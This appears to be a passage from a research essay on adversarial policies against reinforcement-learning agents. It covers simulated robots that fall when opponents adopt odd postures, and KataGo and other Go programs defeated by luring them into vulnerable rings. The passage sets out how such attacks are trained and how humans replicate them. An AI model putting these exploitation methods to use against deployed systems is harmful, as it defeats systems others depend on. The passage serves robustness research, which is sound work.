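Samvelyan and colleagues had to place TiZero in bad starting positions to expose its weaknesses. An adversarial policy instead begins from the normal start and has to cause the victim's failure by how it plays. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this attack in games between simulated robots, where several adversaries won while lying on the ground. The victims' networks responded to these opponents in very unusual ways, which suggests that the adversaries win by creating unfamiliar states. But the victims also easily beat other opponents that were nearly as unfamiliar.

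### Turning a game into a single-agent problem

In a two-player game, the next state depends on the actions of both players. This usually makes learning harder, because the opponent may be learning too. If the victim's policy π_ν is fixed, however, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. When the adversary takes action a in state s, the victim's action b comes from π_ν(·|s), so the probability of reaching s′ is

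T_α(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_ν(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

where T gives the transition probabilities of the original game and the sum runs over the victim's actions (for robots, it becomes an integral). The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with one agent, and the attacker can use any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to solve it. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, only the chance to play against it many times. A fixed victim is also realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it.

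Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries with PPO for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The victims came from an earlier OpenAI project, and the adversaries trained on between 1.5% and 3% as much experience as the victims had.

| Game | Robots | How the adversary wins |
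|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Two humanoids | The victim, a runner, fails to reach the finish line |
| Kick and Defend | Two humanoids | The victim, a kicker, fails to score, and the adversary stays near its goal |
| Sumo Humans | Two humanoids | The victim falls while the adversary is still standing |
| Sumo Ants | Two four-legged robots | The victim falls while the adversary is still standing |

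Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The adversary can therefore change the victim's observations only by moving its own body or touching the victim. The simulator also keeps joints within their limits and stops limbs from passing through each other.

### Winning without standing up

In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversarial blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of games, and the runner fell without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground, with its limbs contorted, and did not try to block the ball.

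The adversary in Sumo Humans can't use this trick, because it loses if it falls. It learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues "blinded" the victims to test whether they failed because of what they saw. They replaced the opponent's joint positions in the victim's observation with fixed values from a typical start of a game and left the victim's network unchanged. The blinded runner lost 78% of games against a normal blocker, up from 47%, but won 99% against the adversary. The adversary must therefore have been winning through the victim's observations of its body, since blinding the victim would not have prevented physical interference.

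Blinding removes all of the victim's information about its opponent, familiar or not, so the test doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the failure. It also gives slight evidence against that explanation. A blinded runner sees a blocker frozen in its starting position for the whole game, however close the runner gets. Such observations must have been rare in training, but they did the runner little harm when the real blocker was on the ground.

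In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave described another experiment, in which the team took a normal opponent that already won many of its games and trained it further against the fixed victim. It didn't improve. Adversaries that started from random weights did find winning behaviour, so the weakness was apparently hard to reach by gradually adjusting a familiar opponent. Gleave suggested that this is partly why self-play had missed it. Two robots that train together can share a weakness, and training doesn't push either one to fix it if the other never exploits it.

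### Does the attack need many dimensions?

Gleave and colleagues expected a victim to be more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. More numbers allow more combinations of values that training never covered. As expected, the adversary won far less often in Sumo Ants, where it controls 15 of these numbers, than in Sumo Humans, where it controls 24.

But the robots differ in stability as well as in the number of dimensions. Gleave told Filan that the four-legged robots have a lower centre of mass, while a humanoid has to keep its balance all the time. Filan suggested a sumo match between an ant adversary and a humanoid victim, which would help separate the two explanations. Gleave agreed this would be interesting, but the published victims did not include such a pairing.

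Gleave also guessed that the attack would be hard in very simple environments where the adversary controls only an x and a y coordinate. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can work in such an environment. Their robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks around on the other side of a road that neither may cross. The robot observes the exact positions of both agents, the boxes and the cart, and how many boxes each agent holds. The human can't affect the task, so the best policy ignores the human.

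Lim and Soh trained five robots, each with a simulated human that moved at random, and all five came close to the maximum return of 6. They then trained three adversarial humans against each robot. The most damaging one reduced a robot's average return by 126%, to below zero. Typically, the human loitered near a corner of the map and the robot froze, sometimes for the rest of the episode. Attacks can therefore succeed with only two coordinates, though high dimension may make them easier.

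### How unusual were the victim's activations?

Gleave and colleagues modeled the density of the victim's activations. They recorded 20,000 time steps of play against each opponent and joined the outputs of two layers into a list of 128 activation values per step. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the activations from games against one normal opponent. This model represents the distribution of those activations as a sum of 20 bell-shaped distributions.

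Under this model, activations from games against the adversary were the least likely. Activations from games against an opponent that acted at random were only slightly more likely, according to the paper. Those from games against other normal opponents were almost as likely as those from new games against the original opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as those from games against the random opponent.

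In the interview, Gleave said that the activations with a random opponent were "much more likely" than those with the adversary, which sounds like a different result. The two descriptions may be compatible, because the model's likelihoods are on a logarithmic scale. A gap of 5 units can look small on a chart, but it makes one set of activations about 150 times as probable as the other.

The Sumo Humans exception shows that low likelihood doesn't imply failure and that the reference set is narrow. The model was trained on games against one fully trained opponent, while the victim had also practised against clumsy opponents early in training, so the model may underestimate how familiar an opponent on the ground was to the victim. But a skilled sumo wrestler from a different training run may have been new to the victim.

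Activation density also doesn't measure the distance between states. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 0.01 in normal games, and an opponent shifts it from its mean by 0.1, or ten standard deviations. Under a single Gaussian, the log-likelihood falls by 10²/2 = 50, even though the activations have moved a Euclidean distance of only 0.1. The opponent's body may also have moved very little.

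Another difficulty, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that some of the unusual activations could be a result of the victim's fall rather than its cause. The victim usually fell when playing the adversary, and its inputs include its own joint positions and velocities, which are unusual during a fall whatever the opponent does. Falling can't explain the low scores for the random opponent in You Shall Not Pass, because the runner almost always reached the finish line against it. But it could explain some or all of the remaining gap between the random opponent and the adversary. One way to check would be to fit and score the model using only the steps before the victim loses its balance.

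### Opponents that are unfamiliar but harmless

Gleave and colleagues tested whether unfamiliarity alone makes a victim fail, using one opponent that acted at random and another that applied no force to its joints and went limp. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the two sumo games, and between 30% and 50% in Kick and Defend. Gleave and colleagues concluded that most victims can cope with unfamiliar observations that are not optimised to cause harm.

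You Shall Not Pass provides the clearest test, because the blocker wins whenever the runner fails to arrive.

| Opponent in You Shall Not Pass | Victim's activations | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Typical | 47% |
| Random | Very unlikely | Under 1% |
| Adversary | Slightly less likely than with the random opponent | 86% |

The Sumo Humans result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a humanoid that moves at random or goes limp soon falls over, and the first to fall loses. Such an opponent would almost never win, even if the victim were so confused that it fell a second later. In Kick and Defend, by contrast, the goalkeeper wins by default if the kicker misses, so its win rate of 30% to 50% could mean that its strange behavior disturbed the kicker or that the kicker often misses anyway. Blinding the kicker to a limp goalkeeper would help distinguish these explanations.

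Another doubt is that practice against clumsy opponents may have taught the victims to handle ones that flail or collapse. The random opponent would then be unfamiliar compared with a skilled one, but not compared with the whole of training. The control still shows that unlikely activations, as Gleave and colleagues measured them, don't by themselves make a victim fail. It is weaker evidence about states unlike any in training.

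Agents with narrower training can fail against a random opponent. *Territory Paint Wars (2026)* reports on a competitive game in which two agents learned by playing each other. After 8,000 episodes, one of them won 73.5% of its games against a random opponent that it never trained with. By episode 12,000, this had fallen to 21.6%, although its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%. The paper attributes the drop to each agent specialising in countering its partner's current policy. Practice against older versions may have protected Gleave and colleagues' victims from this.

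Games against unfamiliar human opponents are a small piece of evidence in the other direction. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), four people each played five games of ant sumo against an agent trained by self-play, and they won only 2 of the 20 games. The agent had never trained with people, but the players weren't trying to find one particular weakness over millions of steps, and they may just have played badly.

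The random control is less useful in cooperative games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that making one member of a trained team act randomly could severely increase the team's failure rate. The random player does harm simply because the others have lost a useful teammate, and the paper criticises earlier work for not separating this effect from an adversary's influence. An adversary that shares the victim's reward can also lower the score by sabotaging its own work. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a training method that prevents such self-sabotage and reports that the method still finds failures in trained policies.

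The best explanation for the failures in the competitive robot games is probably that the adversary's posture is unusual in a particular way. Gleave told Filan his guess was that victims learn cues that work only against normal opponents. For example, a kicker might learn to step to one side depending on which way the goalkeeper is facing. A goalkeeper that twists its body into an extreme position could make this response so strong that the kicker loses its balance. A random opponent would rarely take up such a posture by chance. The same victims had also withstood random pushes in tests by the team that trained them. The contrast between adversarial and random opponents resembles that between FGSM and random noise on Atari screens, where the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

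### Measuring the states themselves

In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023), Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues measured the shift in the victim's observations rather than in its activations. In their attack, the opponent follows the adversarial policy with probability ε at each step and its normal policy otherwise. Setting ε = 1 gives the original attack.

The paper proves that the total variation distance between the state-visitation distributions with and without the attack is at most γε/(1 − γ), where ε is the fraction of steps the attacker controls. For γ = 0.99, this is 99ε, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 1%. The experiments used values of ε such as 0.2 and 0.3, so the evidence at those values comes from measurement rather than the bound.

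Liu and colleagues ran experiments in RoboSumo, another set of wrestling games between simulated robots with several legs. They compared an unrestricted adversary with a restricted one that won equally often, and the restricted one changed the distribution of the victim's observations much less. In further comparisons across three versions of the game, restricted attacks also caused smaller shifts, as measured by Wasserstein distance, KL divergence and Hellinger distance (another measure of the difference between two distributions). An adversary can therefore win just as often while keeping the victim much closer to its usual states.

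Restricting the attacker also made it weaker. With a draw counted as half a win, an adversary with full control scored 0.90 against an undefended victim, while adversaries limited to ε = 0.7 and ε = 0.3 scored 0.78 and 0.59. Evenly matched players would score 0.5, so the attack that stayed closest to normal play did only modest damage. An attack can therefore do some harm without causing large shifts, although the strongest attacks did cause them.

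These distances are also averaged over whole games. An opponent that plays normally 70% of the time will produce mostly normal states, and the victim could still fail during a few strange moments that hardly affect the average. When comparing individual features, Liu and colleagues excluded those that varied little, treating them as unimportant. But an attack may exploit exactly these features, just as it may exploit pixels that never change in training.

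Recent work on robot control suggests that the timing of an attack can matter a great deal. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains an attacker to do the most harm to humanoid motion policies in the fewest attack steps, and argues that attacks spread evenly over time waste effort on states in which the robot is stable. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also trains an attacker, against a controller for the four-legged ANYmal robot in a physics simulator. The humanoid attacker alters the robot's observations and actions directly, within set limits, whereas an opponent in a game can only move its own body. The humanoid work therefore doesn't show whether another robot could cause such failures by its behaviour.

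Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, made novelty part of the attack. Besides rewarding the adversary for beating the victim, they gave it a bonus for exploring. In one version, the bonus was for spreading its visits evenly over many states, and in another it was for moving away from regions it had already explored. The second version succeeded in 83.91% of games in You Shall Not Pass, more than their own run of Gleave and colleagues' method. (This is below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for the best of five adversaries, so the two papers' numbers aren't directly comparable.)

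The adversary rewarded for exploring learned to intercept and block the runner, roughly as a normal blocker does, while the adversary without this bonus collapsed on the ground. The bonus therefore didn't lead to a stranger way of playing. It rewards the adversary for reaching states that are new to it, but those states may be familiar to the victim. Searching widely helps an attacker find weaknesses, but this doesn't show that the weaknesses lie in states the victim has never visited.

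The strongest evidence that unfamiliar states contribute to these failures comes from Lim and Soh's box-carrying robots. The robots first trained with a random human, which changed direction so often that it rarely reached the edges of the map, where the adversaries later loitered. Lim and Soh then trained new robots with a human that picked a direction and kept to it for 5 to 15 steps, so that it covered much more of the space. Against all 15 adversaries, the new robots' average returns stayed between 5.27 and 5.60, almost the same as with a random human.

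The new robots' networks still gave weight to the human's position, so the robots had not learned to ignore it. Lim and Soh suggest that they had learned the right response over a wider range of positions, but did not test this. It is also unclear from the paper whether the 15 adversaries had trained against the new robots or only against the old ones. If only against the old ones, adversaries trained against the new robots might still find a weakness. The human's possible positions were also easy to cover, because the human had only two coordinates. A humanoid opponent has 24, so random movement would cover only a tiny part of what it can do.

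## Are the positions that defeat superhuman Go programs unfamiliar?

The robots that Gleave and colleagues defeated were no better than people at their games, so they may have lost only because they played poorly. Wang and colleagues tried a similar attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human professional. KataGo lost almost every game. Go is also better than robot games for testing familiarity, because an experimenter can change a single stone and see whether the program's evaluation changes.

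### The rules and the program

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points ("eyes") is permanently safe, because the opponent can never fill both. When two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the one with more liberties usually captures the other. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Wang and colleagues used computer rules, under which players score a point for each of their stones and for each empty point in an area that only their stones border. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second.

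KataGo's search uses the network's move probabilities and its estimates of the chance of winning to build a tree of possible continuations. From a position x, it follows the move c with the highest value of

V̄(c) + α π(c) √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V̄(c) is the average of the network's estimates over all positions examined after move c, and π(c) is the probability that the network gives to c. S(x) and S(c) are the numbers of positions examined so far from x and after c, and α is a constant. The second term steers the search towards promising moves that it has not yet examined much. For the opponent's moves, the search subtracts this term and follows the lowest total. Each visit adds one position to the tree. After the search, KataGo usually plays the move after which it examined the most positions.

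The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games of self-play. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it searches with more than about 128 visits per move.

### An opponent that wins when KataGo passes

The adversary is the same kind of program as KataGo, but its network has 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. It starts from random weights and plays only against fixed versions of KataGo, beginning with weaker ones. During its search, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attacker has to be able to run that network but doesn't need to see its weights.

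The first adversary won 99.9% of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It takes one corner, and KataGo surrounds the rest of the board, including a few weak stones the adversary has left there. Human players would agree that these stones were dead and remove them. The computer rules remove them only if KataGo's surrounding groups would survive even if KataGo passed on every turn. If the stones stay, KataGo scores nothing for the area around them. But KataGo passes without capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead.

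In 247 of 250 games that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo passed and lost. After its last move in each game, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had turned off its optional features for more human-like play, so neither unfamiliar rules nor those features explain the mistake.

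Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network misjudges these games because they are very different from self-play. They didn't measure the difference, but two of their results fit the conjecture. First, the adversary's own network, which was trained on such games, judged them accurately. On the adversary's next-to-last move, its mean squared error was 3.18, against 49,742 for KataGo's network. If these errors are in points, the typical errors were about 2 and 223 points. So these positions aren't hard to judge for a network trained on similar ones.

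Even crude, strange play could beat KataGo. A script that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, mostly because of the 6.5-point bonus. A version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to this script and to one that chose all of its moves at random. By contrast, in the robot games where the victim had to fail by itself, random opponents almost never won.

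This weakness mostly disappears with a little search. None of the scripts did well once KataGo used at least 4 visits, and the trained adversary's win rate fell to 15% at 8 visits. When the adversary used a slower search that also simulated KataGo's search, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. With a simple rule that stops it from passing early, KataGo beat the adversary in all 1,600 test games, and the scripts almost never won, even against KataGo without search. Strange play by itself therefore hurt KataGo mainly by leading it to pass too soon.

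### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the rule about passing. This took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. The new adversary wins with the cyclic attack, in which it lures KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group and then captures that group.

| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Won by the adversary |
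|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The adversary won 36 of 50 games against a Go program that used ten million search visits per move. With that much search, a move takes over an hour even on expensive home computers. The result is compatible with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%, and any rate in that range would be very surprising for such a weak player. A member of the team who was a beginner at Go beat the adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. On a public server, where the adversary played more than 2,300 games in a month, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

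The team's Go expert analysed in detail a game that KataGo lost. KataGo had Black and used 1,600 visits per move. White's moves were poor from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, which the expert thought reasonable. At move 20, White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. Such a group would normally count as dead. Elsewhere, White played mostly near the edges and let Black take the centre.

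At move 74, White began to use the "dead" stones, which KataGo, playing Black, had surrounded. Over the next hundred or so moves, White surrounded KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo connected these stones into an isolated group that formed a ring around White's small group. Until White's move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. According to the expert, someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189 the ring was lost, and KataGo could not recover in the remaining 109 moves.

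KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture, too late to save the game. The last chance to save it came on average 8.4 moves before the capture in 25 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, and 6.4 moves before in 25 games against KataGo with less search. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, likewise reports that the program still predicts victory with high confidence many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

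KataGo doesn't seem to avoid rings when it wins, either. The expert looked at ten games that the adversary lost, and each had a ring, either complete or missing one stone. In four games, the adversary could have captured the ring but played the wrong move. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but its moves would also have made sense as routine play by someone far ahead.

### Almost every position is new

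Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions. If a game passes through 250 positions, KataGo's 57 million self-play games contained about 14 billion, or one in 10^162 of the total. Nearly all the middle-game positions that KataGo plays well are missing from its training games, so whether an exact position appeared in training can't explain why KataGo wins some games and loses others. A more useful question is whether the position has a new feature that decides the result.

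The adversary, playing White, opens badly, places its stones unusually low, and seems to abandon a group that it later needs. Strong versions of KataGo would rarely play like this against each other, and the oddities accumulate from the first few moves. But KataGo handles most of them well. In the game above, it built an enormous lead and held it for more than 150 moves, and the expert agreed that the lead was real as long as the ring could be saved. Any general measure of unfamiliarity would probably have flagged the game long before anything went wrong.

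The ring itself is a better candidate for what is unfamiliar. The adversary forms rings and wins only on boards of at least 12 × 12 points. If rings were very rare in KataGo's training, the feature that decides these games would be unfamiliar, even though the program handles everything else.

Nobody seems to have published a count of rings in KataGo's self-play games. In a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He bases this on top professional play, where a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. He also mentions that KataGo's judgment of rings changed dramatically within two months once a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games started from positions with rings, which suggests that such positions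 had been much rarer before.

If large rings appeared in just 0.1% of KataGo's 57 million games, that would still be about 57,000 games. The true number could be far lower, but it is unlikely to be zero, so large rings are probably out-of-distribution but not completely new. KataGo may also have learned little from the rings it encountered. In self-play, its opponent used the same network and presumably misjudged the ring in the same way, so the opponent had little reason to try to capture it.

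How rare rings are also depends on which ones we count. Wu points out that a ring of stones around a single empty point is an eye, and eyes are very common. Only large rings in danger of capture are rare. A person who understands small rings can easily apply the same reasoning to large ones, but the network apparently doesn't.

### One stone apart

One reason to think these positions are close to familiar ones is that they are all valid, since the adversary makes only legal moves. Much of the board also looks ordinary. Each short stretch of a ring is a chain of connected stones next to some empty points and some enemy stones, and such chains occur in every game. A position with a ring may therefore be very close to familiar ones by a measure that compares small patches of the board.

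Wang and colleagues also made pairs of almost identical positions. One pair came from a real game between a team member and KataGo. Changing the colour of one stone in that position breaks the ring. The edit shifts the score by at most one point without changing the number of liberties, the best next moves or the safety of any group. But many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently. The same happened with a simpler position that the team constructed by hand.

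These pairs work as a controlled experiment. Breaking the ring preserves nearly everything else that might be unusual about the position, yet KataGo evaluates the two boards very differently, so general strangeness can't be the whole explanation. Wu found the same pattern in many other positions that the adversary had produced. The error went away when he broke the ring, even if the group inside it stayed surrounded.

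The pairs of positions, one with the ring intact and one with it broken, show that a position KataGo misjudges can be one stone away from one it judges much better. They don't show whether either position is close to those of ordinary self-play, and Wang and colleagues did not measure that distance. The broken-ring position came from the same game or was made up by an experimenter, so KataGo may never have trained on anything like it.

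Lan and colleagues also changed KataGo's play by adding meaningless stones, but search is much more effective against those attacks than against rings. Fifty visits were enough to stop most of the one-stone attacks, whereas the cyclic attack still works at ten million. This is probably because the search averages the network's estimates. If the network misjudges only a few scattered positions, most of the continuations that the search examines will get sensible values, and the average will be roughly right. But a ring stays on the board in nearly every continuation until someone breaks or captures it, so the network keeps making the same error and averaging can't remove it.

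Experiments with more search are consistent with this. The Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and picked the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten, presumably because the search then reached enough positions in which the capture was imminent or had already happened. But the adversary had learned to set its traps further ahead against stronger victims. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

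### Where the two boards separate inside the network

Wang and colleagues ran KataGo without search on the two boards of each pair and compared its activations. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 25, the two boards produce fairly similar activations. At layer 26, the activations differ strongly in two or three channels, across the whole board and not just around the changed stone.

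Two further pairs of boards served as checks. In one, the ring was safe from capture, and the same channels differed less. In the other, the ring was broken on both boards and the extra change didn't affect the game. The effect disappeared in that pair, so these channels don't respond to every small edit.

The channels in layer 26 may recognise rings, but they could instead carry something more general, such as the network's estimate of who is winning. That would explain why the difference extends over the whole board and vanishes when the edit doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues warn that these channels may not be the root of the problem, because a version retrained on ring positions begins to differ noticeably from the old one several layers earlier, around layer 21. The evidence also comes from only a handful of positions, which people chose or built for the purpose.

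Whether the two boards count as close therefore depends on which part of the network is used to compare them. They would be close together in an embedding taken from layer 25 but far apart in one based on those few channels at layer 26. Gleave and colleagues had compared their robots' activations with a model of normal games. Wang and colleagues compared the boards with each other and the original network with other versions, so we can't tell from their results whether activations for ring positions are unusual compared with those in self-play.

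### Why a ring might fool the network

Each layer of a convolutional network combines the numbers at a point with those at neighbouring points, so information about distant stones has to pass through many layers. To judge whether a group is safe, the network needs a rough count of the whole group's liberties. Wu suggests that it learns to pass partial counts along the chain of stones. For example, if it has counted three liberties to the east of a stone and the stone itself has one, it passes a count of four to the stone's western neighbour.

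This procedure works for a straight or branching chain because a count that travels outwards never returns to where it started. In a ring it does return, and unless the network keeps track of where the count came from, it will add the same liberties again on the next lap. KataGo has enough layers for this to happen, since each of its 40 blocks moves a count at least one step, so the count can go around a ring of 20 stones twice.

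Suppose the ring has 5 liberties and is in a race with an enemy group that has 8. The ring will lose the race, so its owner should act at once. But if the network counts the ring's liberties twice, the ring appears to have 10 and to be winning comfortably, and the best move seems to be elsewhere. KataGo does play this way. The forum post, later retitled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, advises human attackers to start filling the ring's liberties even if the race looks hopeless, because the program will often respond with small, slack moves elsewhere.

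Wu is over 70% confident that this is roughly right. He thinks that a correct method for rings would be more complicated and use more of the network's capacity, and that training does little to make the network learn one if the simple method works in more than 99.9% of games. The forum poster doubted that the ring fully explains the failure, because KataGo solves other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, since the program fails specifically when there is a large ring. The edited positions are good evidence that the large ring matters, but they don't show that the network counts liberties by going around it repeatedly. Nobody has yet traced such a count through the network's layers.

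Some of the evidence suggests a broader weakness. Partway through its training, the adversary beat a version of KataGo that played without search, mostly by trapping large groups that were short of liberties. Most of these groups were not rings. At that stage, the adversary almost never won when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. So KataGo's network also misjudges other large groups, but its weakness with rings is the one that persists when KataGo searches. Large groups can be difficult for different kinds of systems too. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a language model on Go positions and found that it was worse at recognising when a move left a group with only one liberty if the group was larger.

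The failure doesn't require a convolutional network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a strong program with a vision transformer, whose layers can connect distant points directly, and it also lost to cyclic attacks. Wu had said beforehand that he didn't know how a transformer would do. The result counts against the part of his explanation that depends on passing information between neighbouring points, but not against the part about scarce training examples. In a later comment on the post *Beyond the Board*, he put more weight on the scarcity of examples. He wrote that self-play explores ordinary races between large groups reasonably well, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over enough to rings, which are too rare for it to learn about directly.

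### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary also won some games against programs it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that probably make them superhuman. These rates are low, but the best human players would almost never beat either program, and this adversary loses to beginners. It was also at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves. Wu tried some test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged the rings.

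People can carry out the attack without a computer. After studying the adversary's games, the team's Go expert won 14 of 15 games on a public server against its strongest KataGo bot, which someone else had set up. The expert also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. The same method beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 search visits per move. Other players have since reproduced the attack against several programs.

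These wins make it unlikely that the failures depend on exact positions. The expert's games followed different moves from the adversary's, and the rings formed in different places with different stones around them. The expert reused the adversary's plan, which was to build a group for the program to surround, surround the program's ring in turn, and capture it before the program reacted. Someone who can use that plan in a new game has learned a general feature of the positions that defeat KataGo.

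As the adversary improved against later versions of KataGo, it won less often against a very early one. The expert guesses that the early version also failed to recognize the traps, but made many needless defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the group. Stronger versions had learned not to make such moves. If this is right, getting better at ordinary Go made KataGo more vulnerable to these traps.

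In the Atari experiments, attacks that worked on several agents suggested a cause other than gaps in any one agent's experience. The Go programs, however, probably share a gap. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo all learned mainly from games between strong versions of themselves, in which large vulnerable rings are presumably rare. If the ring is the unfamiliar part of the position, we would expect a failure on rings in one program to carry over to the others.

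## Does training on one losing position protect against similar ones?

If KataGo loses to rings because they are rare in self-play, practice with rings should fix the weakness. Retraining directly tests whether such practice also protects against similar positions. Researchers train the victim on a losing situation, then train an attacker to look for new failures. If the attacker can succeed only by doing something quite different, the protection probably extends to similar situations. It does not extend far enough if the attacker succeeds with a variation that a person would handle in the same way.

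### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner from You Shall Not Pass, which fell over when its adversary lay on the ground in odd postures. They trained one copy only against this adversary and another against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random before each game. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10% against both copies.

The copy trained only against the adversary could no longer compete with a normal blocker. The other copy lost 57% of its games against the normal blocker, while the original runner lost 48%. This fits Gleave's guess that the original runner had relied on cues that work only against normal opponents.

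Repeating the attack on both retrained runners produced new adversaries that won at least as often as the first one had. The first adversary never touched the runner, but the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. They also beat the original runner, so retraining had not created this weakness.

Gleave and colleagues conclude that retraining does seem to protect against attacks that confuse the victim. If so, practice against one adversary's postures prepared the runner for many others. But adversaries are rewarded for winning by any means, so once tripping works, training doesn't push them to keep searching for confusing postures. Blinding the retrained runners, as Gleave and colleagues did with the original one, would show whether the new adversaries still win partly through what the runners observe.

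### One self-play game in 1,250

KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. KataGo then played both sides to the end, and the network learned from the results which side was really winning. The developers had already used this method to correct KataGo's play in the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence.

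The original adversary's win rate gradually fell. Wang and colleagues report that by May 2023 it won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits per move. The practice positions were written by hand, and the adversary's games produced rings on boards the network had never encountered, so the network must have learned something more general than a list of positions.

Wang and colleagues also found that retraining changed the same few channels in layer 26 that change when one stone breaks the ring. This suggests that retraining affected how the network handles rings in particular, unless those channels only encode the network's estimate of who is winning.

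The protection didn't last once the attacker could train again. Wang and colleagues trained the original adversary further against retrained versions of KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but built them slightly differently.

### Larger rings

As Go players found other kinds of rings that fooled KataGo, its developers added these too, so a larger share of self-play games started from such positions. Tseng and colleagues attacked the networks of December 2023 and May 2024, which had 3.3 and 4.7 times as much of this training as the May 2023 network. The table gives the results for ring attacks, with training compute measured in days on one V100 graphics processor (GPU-days).

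| KataGo network | Cost of training the adversary | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no practice with rings | 2,223 GPU-days from scratch | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 1,155 more | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 more | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 more | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The adversary for May 2023 started from the original one, and each of the last two started from the May 2023 adversary.

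In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the adversary that had beaten the December network to KataGo's training data. By May, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the last adversary in the table, which lures KataGo into forming a larger, oblong ring. This new adversary also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained to beat that network won 27%. So KataGo was already vulnerable to larger rings before its developer added the new positions.

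The team's Go expert tried to copy both methods by hand against the December network. The older method requires a very specific shape inside the ring, and the expert needed more than 20 attempts to win with it at 512 visits. With the larger ring, the expert won on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that practice had reduced the range of attacks that worked, so the older adversary had to build nearly the same shape every time. One person's attempts are weak evidence, but they suggest that KataGo had become much harder to beat with rings like those it had practised on, and less so with larger ones.

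### The gift attack

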